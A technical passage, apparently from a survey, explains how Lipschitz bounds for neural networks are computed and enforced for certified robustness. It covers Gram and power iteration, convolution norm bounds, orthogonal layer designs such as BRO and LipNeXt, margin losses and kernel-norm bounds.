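The speed depends on the gap between the two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂. Each round multiplies the unwanted part of v, relative to the wanted part, by (σ₂/σ₁)². This factor is 0.146 in the example, but it is 0.98 if σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, which makes progress slow. The result also depends on the starting vector. For diag(2, 1) started at (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1 because v has no part along the direction that W doubles. A random start almost never lacks that part entirely, but it can have very little of it.

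### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues avoid the starting vector by working on the whole matrix. Gram iteration sets G₁ = W and then repeatedly takes the Gram matrix of the previous result:

Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ.

So G₂ is the weight Gram matrix WᵀW, G₃ is its square, G₄ is its fourth power, and so on. Each step squares the norm of the matrix, so the bound at stage t undoes the squarings by taking the 2ᵗ⁻¹-th root of the Frobenius norm ‖Gₜ‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

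For the same W:

- G₁ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has Frobenius norm √3, and the bound is 1.732.
- G₂ = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] has Frobenius norm √7, and its square root is 1.627.
- G₃ = [[2, 3], [3, 5]] has Frobenius norm √47, and its fourth root is 1.6181.

The next bound is too high by only about 0.00000002.

These values come from above because the squared Frobenius norm of a matrix equals the sum of its squared singular values. Each step squares the singular values, so the bound at stage t is

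(σ₁^p + σ₂^p + …)^(1/p), with p = 2ᵗ.

The sum includes σ₁^p and has no negative terms, so the result is at least σ₁ at every stage. Stopping at any stage therefore gives a valid upper bound, apart from rounding error.

As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum. The relative error is roughly (σ₂/σ₁)^p / p, and since p doubles at each step, the number of correct digits roughly doubles too. Delattre and colleagues prove that convergence is almost quadratic in this sense if σ₁ is strictly larger than σ₂. If the two are equal, as in an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all 1, the error only halves at each step. For an orthogonal matrix with 1,000 rows, the bound is still 0.3% too high after ten steps.

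Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer to store. If ‖W‖ is 10, ten steps lead to entries of around 10¹⁰²⁴. The algorithm therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm before each squaring, keeps a running total of the logarithms of these divisors, and restores the scale at the end. In the example, dividing W by √3 gives a matrix whose Gram matrix has Frobenius norm √7/3. The square root of that is 0.939, which is well below the true norm, and multiplying by √3 restores 1.627.

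*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) uses Gram iteration because it overestimates rather than underestimates, though rounding can still lower a result slightly. The paper's program truncates numbers to 16 decimal places and keeps a running bound on the resulting error, so that the final result remains an upper bound.

Training also needs a gradient, which shows how the bound would respond to a small change in each weight. The exact norm has a kink wherever its two largest singular values are equal. The Gram bound is smooth for every non-zero matrix, because it is a root of a positive sum of products of the weights. Its gradient has a closed form:

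W(WᵀW)^(2ᵗ⁻¹ − 1) / ‖Gₜ‖_F^(2 − 2¹⁻ᵗ).

For t = 1 this is W/‖W‖_F, the gradient of the Frobenius norm. Using the formula instead of differentiating through every step reduced the memory needed for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, from 9.8 to 4.3 gigabytes. With power iteration, programs usually treat the final vectors as constants, so the gradient leaves out their dependence on the weights.

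Delattre and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. The errors below are averages relative to the true norm.

| Method | Steps | Relative error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 100 | −0.0014 | 10.3 ms |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | −0.0000024 | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration | 10 | +0.0000068 | 1.8 ms |
| Gram iteration | 12 | about +4 × 10⁻¹² | 2.1 ms |

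Some runs of power iteration needed 5,000 steps to converge fully, whereas Gram iteration never needed more than 15. The test used random matrices, which are hard for power iteration because their largest singular values lie close together. It also left out an advantage power iteration has in training, where the weights change so little between updates that it can continue from its last vector, while Gram iteration has to start again.

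### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the filter, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels at each position. This operation is linear, so it has a weight matrix. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 channels (numbers per pixel) going in and 64 coming out, the matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, although the layer's 3 × 3 filters contain only 36,864 different weights.

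Power iteration can run without forming the matrix W, because it only needs the product WᵀWv. Scaman and Virmaux obtain this product as the gradient of ½‖Wv‖² with respect to v, which standard deep-learning software computes automatically. Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, so it needs a more compact representation of the layer.

The Fourier transform gives the eigenvalues of a convolution's matrix if the filter wraps around at the edges, so that pixels on the right edge have those on the left edge as neighbours. With this circular padding, each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place, and the matrix is called circulant. Shifting a complex-valued wave only multiplies it by a number, and a convolution is a weighted sum of shifts, so waves are eigenvectors of every circulant matrix, and the filter's Fourier transform gives their eigenvalues.

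For example, suppose the filter adds each entry of a four-number signal to its right-hand neighbour. The constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (2, 2, 2, 2), so its eigenvalue is 2. The alternating signal (1, −1, 1, −1) becomes zero, so its eigenvalue is 0. The two remaining waves have eigenvalues of size 1.414. The layer's norm is the largest of these sizes, 2.

With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single eigenvalue, with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The layer's norm is the largest norm among these matrices. The layer above splits into 1,024 matrices of 64 × 64 entries, which together have about a thousandth as many entries as the original matrix. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on all of them in parallel and take the largest result.

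Most networks, however, pad the image with zeros. On a two-number signal, the same neighbour-adding filter with zero padding is the matrix W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], whose norm is 1.618, while circular padding gives 2. The circular norm can also be smaller than the zero-padded one, because an image n pixels wide samples only n frequencies in each direction and the filter's strongest response may fall between them. For one layer of ResNet-18, the circular norm was 4.39 and the estimate for zero padding was 4.41. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, therefore multiply the circular bound by a correction factor.

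They also give a method that works directly on zero-padded layers. It repeatedly convolves the filter with itself, which corresponds to taking the Gram matrix of the layer. For example, the neighbour-adding filter (1, 1) becomes (1, 2, 1) and then (1, 4, 6, 4, 1). The absolute values in these filters sum to 2, 4 and 16. The first sum, the square root of the second and the fourth root of the third all equal 2, which is a valid bound for a zero-padded signal of any length. The true norm on a four-number signal is 1.879. Memory limits the number of steps because the filter nearly doubles in width at each one.

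### Comparing the convolution bounds

Small errors in each layer matter because the product compounds them. In 2023, Delattre and colleagues computed product bounds for several networks trained on ImageNet and divided them by the product obtained from 100 steps of power iteration. One rival method, by Sedghi, Gupta and Long, computes all the singular values of a circular convolution exactly. Another, by Singla and Feizi, rearranges the filter into four matrices and uses the smallest of their norms, multiplied by a constant. In a third, from *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2021), Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues search a grid of frequencies for the strongest response of each output channel and then combine the channels.

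| Method | ResNet-18: ratio | Time | ResNet-152: ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram iteration | 1.47 | 0.04 s | 1.92 | 0.26 s |
| Sedghi, Gupta and Long | 1.47 | 185 s | 1.92 | 725 s |
| Singla and Feizi | 88 | 0.50 s | about 84,000 | 2.05 s |
| Araujo and colleagues | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 s | 3 × 10⁹⁶ | 0.12 s |

Gram iteration matches the exact circular method and is thousands of times faster. Araujo and colleagues' bound is loose here because it takes the square root of the sum of the channels' squared norms. If 64 output channels each have norm 1 but respond to different inputs, the layer's norm is 1 and their bound is 8. Such overestimates multiply across layers, so the bound for a 152-layer network becomes very large.

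The ratios do not measure how far any method is from the network's true Lipschitz constant, because the reference is itself a product of layer norms. The reference also uses zero padding and approaches each norm from below, which explains why even the exact circular method has a ratio above 1. A formula that is an upper bound in theory can also give a value below the norm when computed. Singla and Feizi evaluate theirs by power iteration and get 2.03 for a ResNet-18 layer whose norm is 2.05.

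When Delattre and colleagues penalised large layer norms while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one pass through the data took 32 seconds with Gram iteration, 95 with power iteration and 11 with no penalty. Gram iteration still takes longer on larger images, because they have more frequencies. Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, remove this dependence on image size. They treat the filter as a four-way array, indexed by output channel, input channel, height and width, and look for the four vectors of length 1 (one for each index) that give the largest weighted sum of its entries. For a filter of height h and width w, that sum times √(hw) is an upper bound on the layer's norm for images of any size. The search includes the waves of the Fourier transform, rescaled to length 1, so the bound is at least as large as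 the norm at every frequency. It is at most √(hw) times the layer's true norm, which is a factor of 3 for a 3 × 3 filter.

On random filters, Grishina and colleagues' bound was 1% to 13% too high, while Singla and Feizi's was 65% to 165% too high. Computing it added less than 2% to the training time of a ResNet-18, in a test where Gram iteration ran out of memory. But they find the four vectors with a version of power iteration that can stop at a local maximum, so the computed value may be too low. They recommend several random starts to reduce this risk.

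They also account for stride, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The first layer of ResNet-18 has a stride of two, and they give its norm as 8.2. Delattre and colleagues' 2023 figure was 15.91, which is the norm for a stride of one. Skipping positions cannot increase the norm, so 15.91 is still a valid upper bound, but it is almost twice as high as necessary.

Designing the layer around the Fourier transform also avoids the search. The layers in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (2026) store their weights as Fourier coefficients. With one channel, the layer's exact norm is the magnitude of the largest coefficient. With several channels, each frequency has a small matrix, and the layer's exact norm is the largest of these matrices' norms.

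### Attention layers

None of this bounds the Lipschitz constant of a transformer's standard attention layer. Attention takes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, multiplies each by a weight matrix, and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. The weights in the average depend on scores, which are inner products between transformed tokens. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

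An example with three single-number tokens, s, t and −t, shows how steep such a layer can be. Let all the weight matrices equal 1. The scores for the first token are s², st and −st. At s = 0 they are all zero, so the three weights are equal and the output is 0. If s increases slightly, weight moves from −t to t, and the output rises at a rate of

(1 + 2t²)/3.

The slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, where moving the first token from 0 to 0.001 changes its output by about 6.7. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite L works for all inputs. If the tokens are bounded, a finite constant exists, but it can be very large.

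Brau and colleagues describe several attempts to fix this. One replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between the transformed tokens, so that distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, this keeps the slope at s = 0 below 1.7 for every t. This version of attention is Lipschitz, but the bound on its Lipschitz constant grows with the length of the sequence. A smaller change is to rescale the scores during training.

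LipsFormer, a redesigned transformer, replaces the inner product with a scaled cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Layer normalisation usually divides each token by the spread of its own entries. As that spread approaches zero, the division magnifies tiny differences without limit, so LipsFormer only centres the entries. It also weights its skip connections. Brau and colleagues say these designs have been more useful for stabilising training than for certification, and know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

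## How is the constraint enforced during training?

Most methods limit a network's Lipschitz constant by keeping each layer's operator norm at or below 1. If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layer norms bounds the whole network's constant by 1. The constraint has to act during training because dividing each weight matrix by its norm afterwards, though simpler, does little to increase the certified radii. *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (Prach and Lampert, 2022) points out that this division shrinks the network's outputs by the product of all the divisors, so the margins shrink along with the bound. Some methods add a penalty to the loss, others compute the weights through a formula that keeps the norm at or below 1, and others restrict the optimiser to orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1.

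### Penalising departures from orthogonality

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, add a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F².

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1, which makes every singular value 1. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs has too many columns for all of them to be perpendicular, so the condition applies to the rows instead, and WWᵀ replaces WᵀW.

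After each ordinary training step, Cisse and colleagues take one small step to reduce the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This changes each singular value σ to σ + β(σ − σ³), which raises values below 1 and lowers values above 1. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = ½, this is one round of Björck and Bowie's 1971 algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The earlier example, W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], has singular values 1.618 and 0.618. Dividing W by its norm changes them to 1 and 0.382. Five rounds of the algorithm then leave the 1 unchanged and raise the other value to 0.545, 0.737, 0.905, 0.987 and 0.9997. The division comes first because large singular values can overshoot; a value of 3 would become −9. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), three rounds are often enough during training, while the finished network gets more, such as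 15.

Parseval training changes singular values much more slowly. On CIFAR-10, Cisse and colleagues set β to 0.0003, so one update lowers a singular value of 1.618 only to 1.617. Once a singular value is near 1, its remaining distance from 1 halves in about 1,155 updates, or three passes through the training images, while gradient steps on the classification loss keep moving the weights in other directions. Even so, the singular values of a trained fully connected network clustered tightly around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread.

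Even when the layer norms cluster tightly around 1, the constraint is not guaranteed to hold, because a norm can end slightly above 1. If each of 28 layers has norm 1.01, the product bound is 1.32. To certify such a network, one would have to bound its actual norms after training. Cisse and colleagues measured accuracy under a single-step gradient attack and did not issue certificates.

For large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues also avoid computing all of WWᵀW. Each update draws a random subset S of the rows and applies the formula only to the submatrix W_S. This requires only W_S W_Sᵀ, the inner products among the sampled rows, which form a random block of the Gram matrix WWᵀ. In networks with 2,048 units per layer, S contained 30% of the rows, so the block had about 9% of the Gram matrix's entries. Orthogonality is a condition on pairs of rows, and each pair is sampled together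 about once in 11 updates, so every pair is eventually covered. Cisse and colleagues describe this as a Monte Carlo approximation of the penalty. They sample rows uniformly because all rows matter about equally when the matrix is nearly orthogonal.

The Parseval update samples a Gram matrix but, unlike the Nyström method, does not estimate the unsampled entries from the sampled ones. It also gives no bound on the layer's norm.

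Skip connections need separate treatment because adding a block's input to its output can double the Lipschitz constant. Parseval networks instead take a weighted average of the two, such as 0.4 of the input plus 0.6 of the output, which is 1-Lipschitz if the block is. They learn the weights during training.

Tsuzuku and colleagues object that the Parseval bound ignores normalisation layers and that forcing all singular values towards 1 prevents a layer from discarding useless features. The second objection applies to every method that uses orthogonal weights, although such networks can still discard information in layers with fewer outputs than inputs.

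### Spectral normalisation and shrinking gradients

A parameterisation builds the constraint into the layer. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer multiplies its input by W = Φ(θ), where Φ is a formula whose result has norm at most 1. Training differentiates through Φ, so any optimiser and any loss will work. After training, one can usually compute W and store it.

Spectral normalisation is the simplest such formula:

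W = θ / ‖θ‖.

Spectral normalization divides the parameter matrix θ by its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, to get the weight matrix W. For θ = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], the spectral norm is about 1.618, so W has singular values of 1 and about 0.38. Training code usually estimates the norm by power iteration, and stopping the iteration early gives an underestimate, which leaves W with a norm slightly above 1.

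The smaller singular value shrinks gradients in deep networks. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's output, then multiplies it by Wᵀ to pass it to the previous layer. Wᵀ has the same singular values as W, so any part of the gradient along the weak direction shrinks to 38% of its size. If the weak directions of ten such layers line up, that part falls to 0.007% of its original size. If the directions are random, the gradient's typical length still falls to about 6%. The early layers then receive very small gradients and learn slowly.

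Differences between inputs shrink in the same way on the forward pass, so the network's real sensitivity may be far below the bound of 1. Orthogonal weights avoid both problems because they preserve length in every direction.

### Rescaling columns with the weight Gram matrix

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) use the weight Gram matrix to rescale each column separately. With M = θᵀθ, they divide column i of θ by

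√(|Mᵢ₁| + |Mᵢ₂| + …),

the square root of the sum of absolute values in row i of M. For the example, M = [[1, 1], [1, 2]] has row sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of θ by √2 and √3 gives

W = [[0.707, 0.577], [0, 0.577]],

with singular values 1 and 0.41.

To see why the norm never exceeds 1, take any v of length 1 and let w be the vector with entries wᵢ = vᵢ/√rᵢ, where rᵢ is the sum for row i. Then Wv = θw, and

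‖Wv‖² = wᵀMw ≤ Σᵢⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| |wᵢ| |wⱼ| ≤ Σᵢ rᵢwᵢ² = Σᵢ vᵢ² = 1.

The second inequality uses 2|wᵢ||wⱼ| ≤ wᵢ² + wⱼ² and the symmetry of M. No step requires iteration, so there is no error from stopping early.

If the columns of θ are perpendicular, M is diagonal and the rescaling gives each column length 1, so W is orthogonal. Overlapping columns have larger row sums in M and shrink more, which limits the range of the layer's outputs. Prach and Lampert argue that this makes it harder to fit the data, so training favours perpendicular columns even though nothing explicitly requires them. For a trained convolutional layer, they computed JᵀJ, where J is the layer's full matrix, and found that most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others close to 0. In another network, a few off-diagonal entries were clearly non-zero, which is why the layers are only "almost" orthogonal.

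For a convolution, the Gram matrix consists of inner products between filters and shifted copies of filters. The computation needed for the scale factors therefore depends on filter size, not image size. The method also works with zero padding.

### Exactly orthogonal weights

Other formulas make all the singular values equal to 1. The polar factor,

W = θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2),

first shrinks each singular direction by the amount that θ will stretch it. In the example the result is

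[[0.894, 0.447], [−0.447, 0.894]],

a rotation of about 27 degrees with singular values 1 and 1. This is the orthogonal matrix nearest to θ, and the one that Björck and Bowie's algorithm approaches.

Layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT) computes the inverse square root by Newton's method, which multiplies matrices repeatedly. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, found this method unstable. When they started from a standard random initialisation instead of the identity matrix, the resulting layer was not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic.

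The Cholesky method avoids computing a matrix square root. It factors θᵀθ as LLᵀ, where L has only zeros above its diagonal, and sets W = θ(Lᵀ)⁻¹. Then WᵀW = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)(Lᵀ)⁻¹ = I. This makes the columns of θ orthonormal one at a time. In the example, the first column, (1, 0), stays the same, and the second, (1, 1), loses its component along the first and becomes (0, 1), so W is the identity matrix. This W is farther from θ than the polar factor is, at a Frobenius distance of 1 instead of 0.73.

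Lai and colleagues' block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer starts from a tall matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is smaller than m:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of V. Subtracting this projection once would remove that part of the vector, so subtracting it twice, as W does, reverses it. W is therefore a reflection, with n eigenvalues of −1 and m − n of 1. If V is the single column (1, 1), then W = [[0, −1], [−1, 0]], which sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. V must have more rows than columns because a square invertible V, such as the θ of the running example, always gives W = −I, which leaves nothing to learn.

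The formula requires inverting only an n × n matrix, which can be done without approximate iteration. But a single BRO layer can represent only reflections, so it cannot produce the 27-degree rotation above. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and rely on experiments to show that deep networks of these layers perform as well as rival designs.

The Cayley map turns A = θ − θᵀ, which changes sign when transposed, into the orthogonal matrix W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. The matrix exponential of A is also orthogonal, and skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) approximates it with the first few terms of its series, I + A + A²/2 + …. Each extra term requires another convolution.

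SLL, a layer from *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023), has the activation built in and adds the input back at the end. In its basic form,

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where the diagonal matrix D holds the same row sums as in AOL. Wherever the slope exists, it is I − 2θD⁻¹Sθᵀ, with S marking the units that are on. The AOL argument shows that the eigenvalues of θD⁻¹Sθᵀ lie between 0 and 1, so those of the slope lie between −1 and 1, and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. If the columns of θ are perpendicular and every unit is on, the slope is exactly a block reflector.

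Making a convolution filter's weights orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, because its windows overlap. LOT, Cayley and BRO convolutions therefore work in the Fourier domain, where a circular convolution splits into one small matrix per frequency. They apply their orthogonal formulas to each matrix, multiply the transformed image by the resulting matrices and transform the product back. Lai and colleagues first pad the image with zeros to reduce the mixing of opposite edges, and on most data sets they crop the result afterwards. Neither padding nor cropping can increase distances, so the Lipschitz bound still holds, although cropping slightly reduces the output's norm.

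### Moving only among orthogonal matrices

LipNeXt, the billion-parameter design of Hu and colleagues, stores orthogonal matrices as its weights instead of using the formula. An ordinary gradient step would make them no longer orthogonal. Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity and the gradient of the loss is G = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. A step of size 0.06 changes W to [[1, −0.06], [0, 1]], which raises its norm from 1 to 1.03.

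The optimiser therefore keeps only the part of the gradient that turns W and discards the part that stretches it. It computes WᵀG, takes half the difference between this matrix and its transpose, and calls the result B. The new weights are

W exp(−αB),

where α is the step size. Because B changes sign when transposed, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is the product. In the example, B = [[0, 0.5], [−0.5, 0]] and the step is a rotation by 0.03 radians, or 1.7 degrees. LipNeXt uses a version of this step with momentum.

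Matrix exponentials take a lot of computation, but large networks train with small steps, for which the first few terms of the series are nearly exact. Hu and colleagues use three terms for the smallest steps, up to five for larger ones, and the full exponential beyond that. For the rotation by 0.03 radians, three terms stretch every vector by about one part in ten million. Ten thousand such steps would increase the norm to about 1.001, so LipNeXt replaces each weight matrix with its polar factor once per pass through the data. The constraint adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. SOC also truncates the series, but it needs more terms because it exponentiates the whole parameter matrix instead of a small step.

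Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution filters. LipNeXt replaces convolutions with shifts. Each layer multiplies the channels at every pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, moves some of the resulting channels one pixel up, down, left or right, and multiplies by Rᵀ. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so the shift only rearranges them and preserves every distance. The layer then applies another orthogonal matrix and an activation. Information travels one pixel per layer, so combining information from distant parts of an image takes many layers.

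By default, a quarter of the channels move, which gave 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 62.2% when no channels moved and to 79.0% when all of them did. Hu and colleagues suspect that moving every channel erases information about where things were in the image.

Hu and colleagues justify the change with a theorem: a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter just moves the image and may reverse its sign. A distance-preserving filter has to be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, one could shift the copy until only two of them, from opposite ends of the filter, overlapped, and their product would not be zero. This argument requires the filter to be small compared with the image, a condition the theorem omits. Without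 it, there are counterexamples, such as the filter (½, ½, ½, −½), which preserves all distances on a ring of four pixels. The usual 3 × 3 filters on larger images do meet the condition.

### Activations that preserve gradients

Orthogonal weights do not help much if the activation shrinks the gradient. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, but it blocks the gradient through every unit with a negative input. Lipschitz networks therefore tend to use MaxMin, which takes the layer's outputs in pairs and puts the larger number first. The pair (−1, 3) becomes (3, −1), while ReLU would turn it into (0, 3). GroupSort generalizes MaxMin by sorting groups of any fixed size. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so the gradient passes back with its length unchanged.

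MaxMin can still bring inputs together. For example, it gives (−1, 3) and (3, −1) the same output. This is necessary because if every layer preserved all distances, the layers would combine into a single linear layer with an added constant.

LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others alone. This is closely related to MaxMin, because

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2.

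MaxMin is equivalent to rotating each pair of channels by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back. In LipNeXt, the share of channels that go through the absolute value is adjustable and defaults to three quarters.

### Losses that turn the bound into useful radii

A network with L = 1 can have certified radii close to zero if its margins are tiny. Training losses for Lipschitz networks therefore ask for a margin as well as a correct answer. During training, the margin is the true class's score minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the network is wrong. Certification at radius ε requires a margin above √2·L·ε, and the hinge loss charges for any shortfall:

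max(0, √2·L·ε − margin).

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the required margin is 0.71. The penalty is 0.41 for a margin of 0.3 and zero for a margin of 0.9.

The GloRo loss of Leino, Wang and Fredrikson treats the lack of a certificate as an extra class. The extra class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·ε, so it is the highest score exactly when the margin is too small for a certificate. For the earlier network with L = 5 and scores 7, 4 and 2, the extra class scores 6.83 at ε = 0.4, which is below 7, so the prediction has a certificate. At ε = 0.5 it scores 7.54, so the prediction has none. Training minimizes the standard cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the true class's softmax probability, over all the classes including the extra one. Because the extra score depends on L, training can lower the loss by raising the margins or by reducing L. GloRo therefore constrains the network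 through the loss and does not need layers of norm 1.

Prach and Lampert use layers that already have norm at most 1, and they subtract a fixed offset from the true class's score before applying cross-entropy. An offset of √2 corresponds to a radius of 1. EMMA, the loss that LipNeXt uses, adapts the offset to each input so that it penalizes the closest rival class most.

Increasing one image's margin can limit another's. If two images with different labels are 1 apart, their certified radii can add up to at most 1, since no point can lie in both certified balls. An earlier loss, certificate regularisation, rewards every increase in margin, even on images whose margins are already large. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss instead multiplies cross-entropy by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the true class after an offset. This factor is 0.59 at p = 0.1, 0.03 at p = 0.5 and 0.00001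 at p = 0.9, so images with large margins have almost no influence on training. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with certificate regularisation and 0.284 with annealing. The radii also varied less from image to image with annealing than with certificate regularisation.

### Memory and computation

Lai and colleagues give formulas for the computational requirements of several orthogonal convolutions. The table shows the results for one layer with 64 channels and 3 × 3 filters, and a batch of 256 images of 32 × 32 pixels. The calculations use ten inner steps for SOC and LOT, and a BRO matrix V with half as many columns as rows.

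| Layer | Multiplications on images (billions) | Multiplications on weights (billions) | Numbers stored for images (millions) | Numbers stored for weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 9.7 | 0 | 17 | 0.04 |
| SOC | 97 | 0.0004 | 168 | 0.04 |
| LOT | 1.1 | 10.7 | 50 | 168 |
| Cayley | 1.1 | 0.27 | 42 | 6.3 |
| BRO | 1.1 | 0.13 | 42 | 8.4 |

SOC is slow because it repeats the convolution, and LOT is slow because it runs Newton's method on a matrix for every frequency. BRO takes about half as many multiplications on the weights as Cayley, though it stores slightly more. The formulas omit constant factors and the Fourier transforms, so the methods in the last three rows take more computation in practice than their formulas indicate.

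Memory limits how deep a network can be. Lai and colleagues tested different types of layer in the same architecture. They could use 12 layers in the main part of the network with BRO, SOC or SLL, but only six with Cayley or Cholesky and two with LOT.

Hu and colleagues timed whole networks on ImageNet, on a machine with eight H100 processors. One pass through the data took 10.5 minutes for a BRO network with 86 million parameters and 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters. LipNeXt trains reliably with 16-bit numbers and needs no Fourier transforms, whose complex-number arithmetic requires more precision. LiResNet, which estimates its norms by power iteration and penalises them in the loss, took 5.3 minutes with 51 million parameters, but its values sometimes overflowed in 16-bit training.

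The methods still differ in how much computation they need after training. Spectral normalisation and AOL leave ordinary weight matrices or filters, so predictions take no more computation than in an unconstrained network. Cayley, LOT and BRO convolutions can store their orthogonal matrices but still have to apply a Fourier transform to each image and transform the result back. SOC has to apply each convolution several times for every prediction.

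## How can a kernel norm bound a network's sensitivity?

The bounds so far multiply one number per layer. Kernel methods can instead use a single number, the norm of the whole function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the space of functions that a kernel generates. For a suitable kernel, the Lipschitz constant L is at most this norm times a known factor. This norm has a simple formula for kernel machines. Some neural networks also belong to such spaces, but their norms are much harder to compute.

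### The norm of a kernel machine

Written out, the weighted sum that a kernel machine computes is

f(x) = γ₁k(x¹, x) + … + γₙk(xⁿ, x),

with training points x¹, …, xⁿ and weights γₐ. With a Gaussian kernel, each term is a bump of width σ centred on a training point, and the weight sets its height and sign.

The RKHS contains all such sums, for any choice of centres, and their limits. Let k(x,·) stand for the bump centred on x. The inner product of two bumps is, by definition, the kernel value of their centres, k(x, y). The inner product of f with k(x,·) is therefore the sum of the terms γₐk(xᵃ, x), which is f(x) itself:

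f(x) = ⟨f, k(x,·)⟩.

This is the reproducing property. It also gives the norm, because the inner product of f with itself is

‖f‖² = Σₐ Σ_b γₐγ_b k(xᵃ, xᵇ) = γᵀKγ,

a quadratic form in the kernel matrix K. For two training points at 0 and 1 on a line, with σ = 1, the kernel value between them is 0.607, so

‖f‖² = γ₁² + γ₂² + 1.213 γ₁γ₂.

The weights (1, −1) give a norm of 0.887 and the weights (1, 1) give 1.79. The first norm is smaller because the two bumps overlap and partly cancel.

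### From the norm to a Lipschitz constant

By the reproducing property, f(x) − f(y) is the inner product of f with k(x,·) − k(y,·). An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖k(x,·) − k(y,·)‖.

The second factor depends only on the kernel. Its square is k(x, x) − 2k(x, y) + k(y, y), which for a Gaussian kernel equals 2 − 2exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²)). Since 1 − e⁻ᵗ is at most t, this is at most ‖x − y‖²/σ², and therefore

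L ≤ ‖f‖/σ.

In the two-point example, the weights (1, −1) give a bound of 0.887, and the steepest slope is 0.882, halfway between the points. For the weights (1, 1), the bound is 1.79 but the steepest slope is only 0.95.

In *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels*, Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the smallest possible bound on how fast k(x,·) moves as x moves. For kernels that depend only on x − y, the bound is the square root of the kernel's sharpest curvature at its peak, which is 1/σ for the Gaussian. The Laplace kernel exp(−‖x − y‖) has a pointed peak, so it has no finite bound. When x and y are 0.0001 apart, k(x,·) and k(y,·) are 0.014 apart in the RKHS, 141 times as far. A finite weighted sum of Laplace kernel functions still has a finite Lipschitz constant, at most the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the lack of a finite norm bound does not show that such a model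 is fragile.

With other kernels, the functions themselves can be too steep to have a Lipschitz constant. For example, the RKHS of the kernel (x·y)² on the real line contains x², whose slope grows without limit. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, collects conditions that rule this out.

### Setting the norm during training

*Training Lipschitz continuous operators using reproducing kernels* (van Waarde and Sepulchre, 2021) calls a kernel nonexpansive if ‖k(x,·) − k(y,·)‖ never exceeds ‖x − y‖. With such a kernel, a function's kernel norm is an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant L. The companion paper, *Kernel-based models for system analysis* (2021), proves that Gaussian kernels are nonexpansive if their width σ is at least 1 (in the notation used here). It proves the same for the kernel (1 + ‖x − y‖)exp(−‖x − y‖), which resembles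 the Laplace kernel but has a rounded peak.

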